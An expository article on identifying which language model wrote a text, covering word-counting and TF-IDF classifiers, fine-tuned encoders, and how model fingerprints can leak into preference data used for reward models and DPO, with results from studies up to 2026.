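# Identifying which language model wrote a response from its text alone

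## What it means to attribute a text to a language model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all work this way, but they answer the same request with different wording and formatting habits. Attribution is the task of identifying which model wrote a text using only its words and formatting, without account records or metadata.

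Attributing a text to a language model means having a program identify which model wrote it, when the program has not seen that text before. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) compares a journalist's article with the texts that eight language models of the time generated from its headline, which was about Putin, Xi and Trump and dated from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. The text from a model called CTRL broke off at a "read more" link and continued with a question about whether the world needed "another Ebola scare or two". The text from GPT, an early OpenAI model, turned into a scene from a novel in which a woman speaks softly about being far from home. XLM's text described China as "under Mao Zedong". Facebook's FAIR model produced sentences about federal agencies and new threats that could pass for a news agency report.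 Someone who had read a few hundred samples from each model would probably start to guess correctly which one wrote a new text.

### The task and its yardstick

Attribution is usually set up as a closed-set problem. A researcher chooses N candidate generators (a generator is the language model that produced a given response), collects responses from each, and labels every response with its source. An attribution classifier trains on most of these responses. For any response, it outputs a probability for each candidate and picks the most probable one. The researcher measures accuracy only on the remaining responses, which are kept out of training, because a classifier could score perfectly on its training data by memorising it. If the N generators supply equal numbers of responses, random guessing is right 1/N of the time, which is the chance level.

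In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models wrote a response: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained on 10,000 and held out 1,000. Their best classifier reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for chance.

A figure like that is only meaningful if the data are fair. If one generator wrote 60% of the texts, a program that always named it would score 60% without reading anything. If the generators answered different prompts, the classifier could learn the topics instead of the style. Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026) guard against this by giving every prompt to all five of their model families, asking for similar lengths, and keeping a prompt only when all five texts pass the same filter. Uchendu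 and colleagues checked afterwards whether topic could explain their results. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the classifier is right when it names a generator with what share of that generator's texts it finds. A classifier that relied on short word sequences and the texts' topics reached an average F1 of only 0.38, while their best classifier scored 0.90, so topic cannot explain most of the best classifier's success.

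A closed-set method also attributes text from a model outside the candidate list to one of the N candidates. Researchers differ in what they count as one candidate. Sun and colleagues use a particular model version. Ko and colleagues treat a whole family as one author, so everything from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is labelled GPT. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, treat different settings of a single model as different authors.

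Why does accuracy above chance show anything about the models? Think of each generator as a probability distribution over possible texts. If two generators had the same distribution, every text would be equally likely to come from either, and no classifier, however good, could beat a coin toss on average. Once the distributions differ, the best possible classifier names whichever generator gives the text the higher probability. For two equally frequent generators with distributions $p$ and $q$, its accuracy is

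$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts $y$, and TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. Suppose generator A opens 30% of its responses with "Certainly", generator B opens 10% that way, and they differ in nothing else. The best rule is to answer A on seeing "Certainly" and B otherwise. It is right on 30% of A's texts and 90% of B's, which averages to 60%, and the formula gives the same figure with a distance of 0.2.

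A classifier's measured accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance. Apart from sampling error, a score of 60% means the distance is at least 0.2, while a score of 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak. High accuracy also need not mean that the texts feel very different to a reader, because one word that a generator always used and its rivals never did would be enough for 100%.

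Accuracies need to be compared with chance, because researchers describe similar results in quite different terms. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart responses that one Llama model had written at five different temperatures (the temperature controls how much randomness there is in picking each token). They got 37.9% accuracy, where chance was 20%, and called it marginal. Tay and colleagues got accuracies of about the same multiple of chance for settings of an older model, Grover, but concluded that the settings were fairly straightforward to tell apart. Both results are far below the near-perfect scores that Sun and colleagues report for models from different companies.

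### What attribution is not

People often confuse attribution with machine-text detection, which only determines whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Uchendu and colleagues treat these as separate problems and add a third, deciding whether two texts come from the same source without identifying it. Detection can be easier than attribution. When Tay and colleagues added human-written articles as another class, their classifiers distinguished the human articles with over 90% accuracy but still confused many of the machine variants with one another.

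Unlike attribution, which relies on regularities that nobody planted, watermarking requires the company that runs the model to mark the text deliberately. The company skews the model's choice of tokens to leave a statistical mark that a matching test can find later. As Ko and colleagues point out, watermarking works only for providers who choose to do it.

Attributing a text to a model is different from asking a model for its name. The model's reply depends on what its developer put into the training data or into the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and it may be wrong. Asking is also impossible when only the text is available, as with a paragraph pasted into an email.

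### From the Federalist papers to neural text

The idea of identifying writers by counting dates back at least to the late nineteenth century, when Thomas Mendenhall compared the word lengths of Bacon, Marlowe and Shakespeare. The classic success came with the Federalist papers, 85 essays by Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, attributed all twelve to Madison by comparing how often each man used particular words. They relied mostly on filler words such as "of" and "upon", since the frequency of a word like "war" depends more on an essay's subject than on its author. Mosteller's example in The Harvard Crimson's *Mosteller Joins Federalist Query* was "enough", which Hamilton used often and Madison rarely. Later researchers counted short sequences of words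 and parts of speech, then moved to neural networks that learn their own features. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) traces this development up to today's classifiers.

For nearly all of this history, the authors were people. Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution*, brought machine text into the field by generating imitation Latin to see whether it could serve as extra training material for human authors who had left little writing. Researchers began treating the machine as the author in 2020. In April of that year, Tay and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could recover Grover's settings from its output, with about 49% accuracy on average over ten tasks, against 29% by chance. In November, Uchendu and colleagues published the experiment with the headlines. They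 had 1,066 articles from each of nine sources (eight models and the human journalists), so chance was 11%. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used measures such as word count, commas and sentence length gave the average F1 of 0.90 and beat all the neural networks they tried. The hardest sources to identify were the journalists and Grover, which its makers had trained to write news. By 2024, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, treated each language model as an author with its own style and applied the old methods to ChatGPT and Claude.

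### Preference pairs and reward models

Attribution can help trace misuse, and it is also relevant to how developers train language models to give better answers. Much of that training uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator who labels them may be a person or another language model.

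A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, and the score then stands in for human preference while the language model trains. The pairs contain orderings and no scores, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in this form:

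$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model scores the first response 2 and the second 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same penalties, because the formula uses only the difference.

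Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the score:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, the denominator is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this training began, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to that reference. A response scores well if training has made it more likely than before. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the one-point difference in the example arises when the chosen response has become about 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 1/148 as likely. Over 300 tokens, this is an average change of under 2% per token. Each DPO update raises the probability of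 the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order.

Both methods learn from the label and the text, and neither formula includes the annotator's reasons. In the basic recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, one model writes both responses. The model's name cannot predict the label in such a same-generator pair, because it is the same for both responses. But new responses and labels cost money, and Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse published preference data. Those data often come from more than one generator.

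*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and used a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard through three sizes of Llama 2 to much weaker systems such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Four different models, chosen at random, responded to each instruction, producing 255,864 responses in all. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Any two of the four with different scores can form a preference pair, and the two responses in a pair always come from different models.

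Cui and colleagues mixed models deliberately because they wanted responses that differed clearly in quality, and four samples from one model tend to be alike. They also saw that style and quality might become linked in the data, so they included models of several sizes from the same line to make the same style appear in both good and bad answers. This seems sound for Llama 2, which has three sizes in the pool. It can do little for Bard or Pythia-12B, each the only model of its line there, and Alpaca-7B is unlikely to have beaten GPT-4 on more than a small share of the prompts they both answered.

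Later projects kept the design. *Tulu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) also drew four models per prompt from an updated pool and used GPT-4o to rate the responses. It added prompts for which a response from the project's own model was compared with one from an outside model. In pooled data like this, any model's response can be chosen or rejected. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a much simpler method, in which one small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller one writes every rejected response. A program that could recognise the two models would label all of this fixed-pair data correctly without assessing the quality of the responses.

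A reward model is well equipped to recognise which language model wrote a response. It usually starts as a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number. Sun and colleagues reached 97.1% with a similar classifier, a text encoder built from a language model with one added layer that outputs a probability for each candidate. The two networks differ mainly in their last layer and training labels. So if a fairly small classifier can identify which model wrote a response, a reward model can pick up the same information. The remaining question is whether it does so when that information helps predict which response the annotator chose.

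## Classifiers that count words

The simplest attribution classifiers count how often words occur in a response and compare the counts with those typical of each candidate model, which doesn't require a neural network. Mosteller and Wallace used a similar method to distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's. With five to eight recent chat models as candidates, word-counting classifiers often identify the right one more than 80% of the time.

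### From a response to a list of numbers

A bag of words represents a text by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. In the sentence "Certainly, here is a simple soup and a simple salad", "a" and "simple" each occur twice and the other six words once. To make responses comparable, the researcher fixes a vocabulary, usually the words in the training responses, and gives each word its own place in a list of counts. A 200-word response then becomes a list of perhaps tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero.

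Many researchers also count n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring items. Word pairs such as "based on" preserve some of the word order that single-word counts lose. Character n-grams are short strings such as "n't" or "ing", and can also include punctuation and capital letters. Part-of-speech n-grams replace each word with its grammatical category, so "a simple soup" and "the old car" both become article, adjective, noun. They capture how a generator builds sentences but little of what the sentences are about.

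In raw counts, words like "the" and "and" have by far the largest numbers. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) reduces the weight of words that occur in most texts:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{M}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in response $d$, $M$ is the number of training responses, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of training responses that contain $w$. With 50,000 training responses, a word that occurs in 5,000 of them gets a weight of log 10, or about 2.3, per occurrence. A word that occurs in only 50 gets 6.9, and one that occurs in every response gets zero.

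TF-IDF comes from document search, where rare words are the best guide to a document's topic. The textbook formula gives no weight to words that appear in every response. This is a drawback for attribution because filler words often help identify the author, as they did for the Federalist papers. Scikit-learn, the Python library used in several of the studies below, adds 1 to the logarithm so that even "the" keeps some weight. In the two studies below that compared TF-IDF with plain counts, TF-IDF did not clearly do better.

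### Logistic regression

The classifier now has to turn the list of numbers into a probability for each generator. Logistic regression does this with a weighted sum. For two generators, A and B, the formula is

$$P(\text{A} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $x_j$ is the count (or TF-IDF value) of feature $j$, $w_j$ is the coefficient of that feature, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A positive coefficient means that the feature points to A, and a negative one that it points to B. Say $b$ is 0, "certainly" has a coefficient of 1.2 and "according to" has −1.5. A response with one "certainly" and no other feature that counts gets a probability of 77% for A. If it also contains one "according to", the sum is −0.3 and the probability falls to 43%.

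To fit the coefficients to the training responses, the computer usually starts with all of them at zero, which gives every response a probability of 50%, and adjusts them step by step. The adjustments are meant to lower the same logarithmic penalty as in reward-model training, applied here to the probability of the true generator. There are often more features than responses, so the classifier can easily fit the training data perfectly and still do poorly on new responses. For example, a large coefficient on a word that occurs in only one training response would attribute that response correctly but help with no other. Most implementations add a second penalty for large coefficients to keep the classifier from relying on such coincidences.

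With more than two candidates, each generator $k$ gets its own constant and coefficients, and so its own weighted sum $s_k$. The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

A language model ends with the same operation as a classifier that counts words. It computes a weighted sum of features for every possible next token, then uses softmax to convert these sums into probabilities, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. However, a language model has learned its features, while the classifier uses word counts.

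Logistic regression is easy to interpret. Sorting the coefficients shows which features count most for each generator, and Sun and colleagues used this to list characteristic phrases, such as "certainly" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude. But a word with a small coefficient may still be a good cue on its own, because when two words nearly always occur together, the fit can divide the weight between them or give most of it to one.

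If a reward model's score were just a weighted sum of word counts, the Bradley–Terry formula would become a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' word counts. Fitting this reward model on fixed-pair data would then be the same calculation as fitting a classifier to tell the generator of the chosen responses from the generator of the rejected ones. Real reward models use far richer features than word counts, but they can also represent which words a response contains.

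### Why weak cues add up

Few words are reliable evidence by themselves, since nearly every model uses nearly every common word. The method works because a response contains many weak cues at once. Consider 20 yes/no features, such as whether a response contains "overall" or a question mark. Each occurs in 60% of generator A's texts and 40% of generator B's, and the features are independent of one another within each generator's texts. Any one of them gives an accuracy of 60%. Now count how many of the 20 are present, and answer A if there are more than ten, B if there are fewer, and toss a coin at exactly ten. For $n$ features, where $n$ is even, the accuracy of this majority vote is

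$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,n-k} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{n/2}\, 0.6^{n/2}\, 0.4^{n/2}.$$

Accuracy is about 81% with 20 features and about 98% with 100. It rises because the distance between the two generators' averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random spread grows only with its square root. With 20 features, A's texts average 12 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so many fall below the cut-off at 10. With 100 features, they average 60 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the cut-off at 50 is about two standard deviations away and few texts fall below it.

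This vote is a logistic regression in which all coefficients are equal. In the example with 20 features, the best coefficient for each is 0.81 and the constant is −8.1, so a text with 13 of the features has a 92% probability of coming from A. Fitting the regression gives larger coefficients to features that are stronger cues, which a simple vote can't do.

Real features are correlated, so the gain is smaller. A generator that writes "don't" in a response will probably also write "it's", and a long response contains more of everything. If the 20 features came in ten pairs that always agreed, the vote would effectively have only ten features and would be right 73% of the time. Even mild correlation lowers accuracy a lot when there are many features. If any two of the 100 features had a correlation of 0.1 within each generator's texts, accuracy would fall from 98% to roughly 73%. Adding more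 features of the same kind would hardly raise it, because they would mostly repeat information from the first 100.

Preference pairs make recognition easier. If a pair contains one text by A and one by B, a classifier can assign the text with more of the features to A. With the original 20 independent features, this is right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for a single text, because both texts contribute evidence. A reward model always trains on two responses together, so cues too weak to identify the writer of one response reliably may still be strong enough to separate the two responses in a pair.

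### Early results on chat models

McGovern and colleagues counted word, character and part-of-speech n-grams, kept up to 2,000 features of each kind, and used gradient boosting instead of logistic regression. Gradient boosting fits small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It can use combinations of features that logistic regression's weighted sum misses. This ability seems to have mattered little, since logistic regression performed about as well in their first experiments.

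The method was tested on two published collections, each with three classes: human writers and two language models. Most of the texts were 300 to 500 words long. In the first collection, the F1 score was 0.93 for the human texts, 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.93 for Flan-T5, an older Google model. In the second, it was 0.88 for the human texts, 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. The paper's results put Flan-T5 in a collection called Ghostbuster and Claude in one called OUTFOX, but its description of the data has them the other way round, so it is unclear which collection is which. The scores are high in both, so this doesn't affect the general finding.

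McGovern and colleagues compared feature types in tests that separated one model's texts from human ones. Character n-grams alone reached an F1 of 0.96, part-of-speech n-grams 0.88, and word n-grams only 0.77 for one model and 0.86 for another. The researchers attribute the lower word scores to words' dependence on topic. Another likely reason is that they counted only sequences of two or more words (three or more, according to the paper's appendix). This left out single words, which most other studies rely on, though character n-grams capture many of the short ones.

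Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained a separate classifier for each combination of prompt and target model. They chose 22 models from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and collected 50 responses from each model to each prompt. Each classifier used the target model's 50 responses and 50 drawn at random from the other models. They fitted a logistic regression to 80 of these 100 responses and tested it on the other 20. They then averaged the accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, over 200 prompts of the same type.

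On English prompts, bag of words reached between 92.0% (Qwen2-72B) and 95.8% (GPT-4o mini) accuracy for the seven target models whose results are listed in full. TF-IDF did slightly worse for all seven, at 88.4% to 94.4%. Length alone, measured in words or characters, gave 63% to 78%, so it carries a good part of the signal, although counting words adds a great deal. Accuracy tended to be higher on prompts about mathematics or in other languages such as Chinese.

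Sun and colleagues fitted one logistic regression for all candidates and all prompts, using TF-IDF on single words and word pairs and the same data as for their neural classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 85.5% on the five chat models (chance was 20%) and 83.7% on four smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B (chance was 25%).

The three studies' scores don't show whose classifier was best, because their tasks differed. Huang and colleagues had an easier task than Sun and colleagues. Each of their classifiers chose between only two answers and had trained on 80 other responses to the same prompt it was tested on. If one model nearly always suggests tomato when asked for a soup recipe, the word "tomato" identifies that model on that prompt, but it doesn't help when the prompt is about tax law. Sun and colleagues needed features that separate five models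 at once across thousands of prompts. McGovern and colleagues had three classes, one of which was human writing, and reported F1 instead of accuracy.

In Huang and colleagues' data, half of the responses came from the target model. A detector's 95% accuracy in this balanced two-way test does not imply 95% accuracy in attributing text among 22 models. If a detector that was right 95% of the time on both the target's responses and everyone else's were given 100 responses from each of the 22 models, it would correctly flag 95 of the target's responses, but it would also flag 105 of the other 2,100. More than half of its positive answers would be wrong.

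*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker result, on about three million texts from twelve models and from human writers. Gradient boosting on bags of words named the right source 53.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a neural classifier. The human texts were easy to identify, with an F1 of 0.99, so nearly all the errors were confusions between models. F1 for the models ranged from 0.39 for Mixtral-8x22B to 0.62 for DBRX and Gemma-7B. Part of the explanation must be the list of candidates, which included three models from Mistral, two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of WizardLM-2. A classifier that recognised every family perfectly would still have to guess between models in the same family. A shortage of training data can't be the explanation, since there were far more texts than in any of the other studies.

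### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

Simple counts still work on newer models, even though these write more fluently. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested one model from each of eight families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight answered 799 open-ended prompts. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier couldn't benefit from the topic. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values of words, word pairs and character n-grams reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by chance.

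This is lower than Sun and colleagues' 85.5%, but Modarres and colleagues had eight candidate models instead of five, and only about 640 training prompts. They also tried other features with the same kind of classifier. Measures of length, layout, punctuation and repetition gave 52.4% accuracy, and vocabulary statistics combined with part-of-speech sequences gave 60.7%. A general-purpose text embedding from OpenAI (a list of numbers from a neural network that they did not train further) gave 66.0%. Adding all of these to the word and character counts raised accuracy by just over one percentage point, to 81.4%, so the counts already contained most of the useful information in the other features.

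The most obvious cues were then removed in steps. Cutting words from the beginning and end of each response lowered the word-counting classifier's accuracy to 76.3%. Removing the formatting as well lowered it to 72.5%, and putting everything in lower case without punctuation or emojis lowered it to 67.8%. That is still more than five times chance, and it must come from the choice of words and how they combine. Closely related models were much harder to tell apart. On six pairs of Llama models, the same method scored between 59% and 69%, where chance was 50%.

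Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set a harder test in one respect, because the models were told to imitate other writers. Six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of GPT-5.2, each received sample reviews by one of 100 Amazon customers and had to write a new review in that person's style. Gupta and Ishihara then used random forests to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart. Accuracy was 86.7% with bag of words and 86.8% with TF-IDF, about the same as the 86.5% with features from a neural network trained to represent writing style. The models evidently kept some of their own habits even when told to imitate a person.

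The classifiers often confused GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro. They did worst on Gemini 3 Pro, at under 74%, and most often mistook its reviews for human ones. Gupta and Ishihara found that Gemini 3 Pro had copied whole sentences and phrases from the sample reviews, so some of its text was human writing. Part of the classifiers' overall accuracy may also come from typography. The list of the twenty most useful bag-of-words features contains six contractions twice, among them "I've" and "don't", probably because some texts had straight apostrophes and others curly ones, so the program counted the two versions as different words. If so, converting all the apostrophes to one style would remove that part of the accuracy.

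The highest score on recent systems, and the one that needs the most caution, comes from *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026). Żatuchin collected answers to questions about gifts, companies and brands from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity's sonar-pro, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. Logistic regression on character n-grams, tested on prompts not used in training, attributed 97.8% of 5,028 answers correctly using only the first 800 characters of each. Always naming the most frequent system would have been correct for 31.5%. Hiding brand names and all capitalised words barely changed the accuracy.

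But 24 formatting statistics, such as the share of lines in lists and the average sentence length, reached 95.8% without any information about which words an answer contained. Some of that score reflects how Żatuchin gathered the data. The systems did not all answer the same sets of prompts, and one set often asked for sources while the others didn't. When he tested the classifier on that set after training on the rest, it attributed none of the 120 Grok answers to Grok, though a different version of Grok may also have contributed. The scripts that collected most of the answers also used a low temperature, 0.3, whereas Modarres and colleagues used 1.0. A lower temperature makes a system's answers less random and more alike, which probably made them easier to recognise.

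Longer texts should help any method that counts cues, because they contain more of them. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiGhostBench* with 928 books in six languages, written by five recent models and averaging about 59,000 words each. With one to five training books per model, a fine-tuned neural classifier often did better. With ten to thirty, the n-gram classifier improved more than any other method and was frequently the best, and the top scores in several languages were close to perfect. Greco and colleagues suggest that counts need more data before their estimates become reliable.

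More data did not help when the language changed. After training on books in one language, the n-gram classifier scored close to zero on most of the others. It fell below chance because the test let a classifier name nobody when its confidence was low. Counts from Italian books are of little use for Chinese ones, which share almost no words with them. Synonyms within one language pose the same problem. In a bag of words, "begin" and "start" are as unrelated as "begin" and "soup", so a classifier has to learn the significance of each word separately.

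## Fine-tuned encoders

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and has already learned from large amounts of text which words have similar uses. Unlike a bag of words, it gives "begin" and "start" similar numbers and takes word order into account. To make it an attribution classifier, a researcher adds one output layer and trains the network briefly on labelled responses. Ko and colleagues did this with texts from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one Mistral model and one Llama model. Their classifier attributed 99.6% of the held-out texts correctly, compared with 20% expected by chance.

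### From a text to a probability for each model

The encoder splits a response into tokens and computes a vector for each one. A token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so "spring" gets different numbers in "spring flowers" and "a metal spring". The average of the $n$ token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ stands for the whole response, and the output layer computes a score $s_k$ from it for each candidate $k$:

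$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad s_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k.$$

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. This last step is the same logistic regression as in the word-counting classifiers, with the vector in place of the counts. In Ko and colleagues' classifier, $v$ has 3,584 numbers, so the output layer for five candidates has only 17,925 weights and constants, while the encoder underneath has about seven billion.

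Training lowers the same logarithmic penalty as in logistic regression, known as the cross-entropy loss. With $k^*$ as the true generator, the loss and its slope with respect to each score are

$$L = -\log P(k^* \mid x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = P(k \mid x) - [k = k^*].$$

The square bracket is 1 for the true generator and 0 for all others. A five-way classifier that has learned nothing gives every candidate 20%, for a loss of 1.61, and one that gives the true generator 90% has a loss of 0.11. The second formula shows how each training response changes the scores. If Claude wrote a response and the classifier gives ChatGPT 50% and Claude 30%, the update raises Claude's score with a strength of 0.7 and lowers ChatGPT's with a strength of 0.5. Fine-tuning then passes the same correction back into the encoder, which changes how it computes the vectors. A word-counting classifier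 has no equivalent step, because training doesn't change its counts.

Adjusting all the weights of a large encoder takes a lot of memory. For their largest encoder, Sun and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $B$ is 4,096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 4,096. They use a rank $r$ of 16, so $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. They set $\alpha$ to 32, which doubles the correction.

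The rest of their training setup also requires little computation. The classifier receives only the first 512 tokens of each response and makes three passes through the training data, in batches of eight. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 0.00005 over the first tenth of training and then falls gradually. With 10,000 responses from each of five models, training takes 18,750 updates.

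### Why the encoder needs fine-tuning

An encoder not trained for attribution does worse at it than word counts. In Modarres and colleagues' test with eight models, the unmodified OpenAI embedding scored 14 points below word and character counts. This kind of embedding mainly represents a text's topic, which is the same for all eight models' answers to a question.

Modarres and colleagues checked this by averaging the vectors of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracting that average from each answer's vector. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, so the original vectors contained information about the generator that the topic had obscured. This method can't be used to attribute a single text, because it needs the other seven models' answers to the same prompt. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect without those answers, because it teaches the encoder which differences between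 texts are associated with the generator and which only with the topic.

A reward model gets some of this benefit automatically. Its last layer is also a weighted sum, so the difference between the scores of two responses is $w \cdot (v_1 - v_2)$, and whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they largely share a topic.

Ko and colleagues compared four methods that fine-tune an encoder with five that use unmodified language models to compute fixed statistics, such as how predictable each token is. On the same texts, the fine-tuned encoders all reached at least 99.5%, while the other methods reached between 44% and 76%.

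### Results on models of 2025 and 2026

The 99.6% comes from Sun and colleagues' recipe, which Ko and colleagues retrained on nearly 30,000 texts per model, covering news articles, encyclopaedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. The test used 9,985 texts from 1,997 new prompts, and the classifier got about 44 wrong. The score is more impressive because the models were told to write only 90 to 220 words, without headings, lists or other markdown formatting. Length still varied somewhat, with Claude's texts averaging 199 words and Mistral's 162, but it can't have helped much in separating Claude from GPT and Gemini, which averaged 195 and 193.

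The test texts were of the same four kinds and came from the same model versions as the training texts. Accuracy fell to 72% on texts from later versions of the five model families.

The four fine-tuned encoders differed in their training objectives. Some used cross-entropy, while others pulled the vectors of texts by the same generator together and pushed those of different generators apart. All four scored between 99.50% and 99.58%, so the objective made almost no difference. Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, scored 99.72%. It trains a small LoRA correction for each family so that a language model predicts that family's texts better, then compares how probable a new text is under each corrected model. This approximates the ideal rule, which is to name the generator that gives the text the highest probability. ATLAS has a much larger advantage on later model versions.

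An exception to this pattern is OpenTuringBench, a collection of news articles written by seven small open models, where Sun and colleagues' recipe reached 89.9% and the other three encoder methods reached at least 99.8%. One of the three, DA-MTL, adds a second output layer for telling human from machine text, but Ko and colleagues had switched this layer off. As they describe it, the remaining model has the same design as Sun and colleagues', with one linear layer on the average vector, trained with cross-entropy. The ten-point gap is therefore more likely to come from some detail of the training run than from the method.

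Other recent work has used older and smaller encoders. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied a classifier based on BERT, a Google encoder from 2018, to academic abstracts processed by GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, with human abstracts as a further class. The classifier did well on human and GPT texts overall, but it still attributed human writing to a model fairly often.

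The newest language models can do part of the task without being trained for it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five such models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without providing examples or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for about 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 59%. For texts from the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 named the right developer 35% of the time and Opus 5.5 20%.

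These percentages measure how often a model correctly identifies a developer's texts, and they make its answers seem more reliable than they are. Out of every 100 texts in the collection, about 38 came from the three big developers and 62 from the others. Opus 5.5 got about 37 of the 38 right but about 50 of the 62 wrong. Many of these wrong answers named Anthropic or OpenAI. If all of them had named one of the big three, an answer naming a big-three developer would have been right less than half the time.

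Prompted models are also poor at naming exact versions. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same developer. Desai and colleagues found that success depends on how long a model has been public, presumably because newer models' writing is rare or absent in the prompted model's training data. A fine-tuned encoder can learn to recognize a version on the day of its release if someone collects enough of that version's responses.

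### The 2024 models in detail

Sun and colleagues tested models from 2024, but they varied the set-up more widely than the later studies did. They collected the chat models' responses between November 2024 and February 2025. The versions of four chat models are clear, but for Grok, the paper's main text names Grok-2 and its appendix lists Grok-Beta.

Besides the five chat models, they tested two groups of four. The instruct group contained the small open models from the word-counting test (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), which their developers had trained to follow instructions. The base group contained the same models before that training, when they could only continue a text. The chat and instruct models answered prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues and instructions, and the base models continued text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Every group had 10,000 training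 and 1,000 test responses per model.

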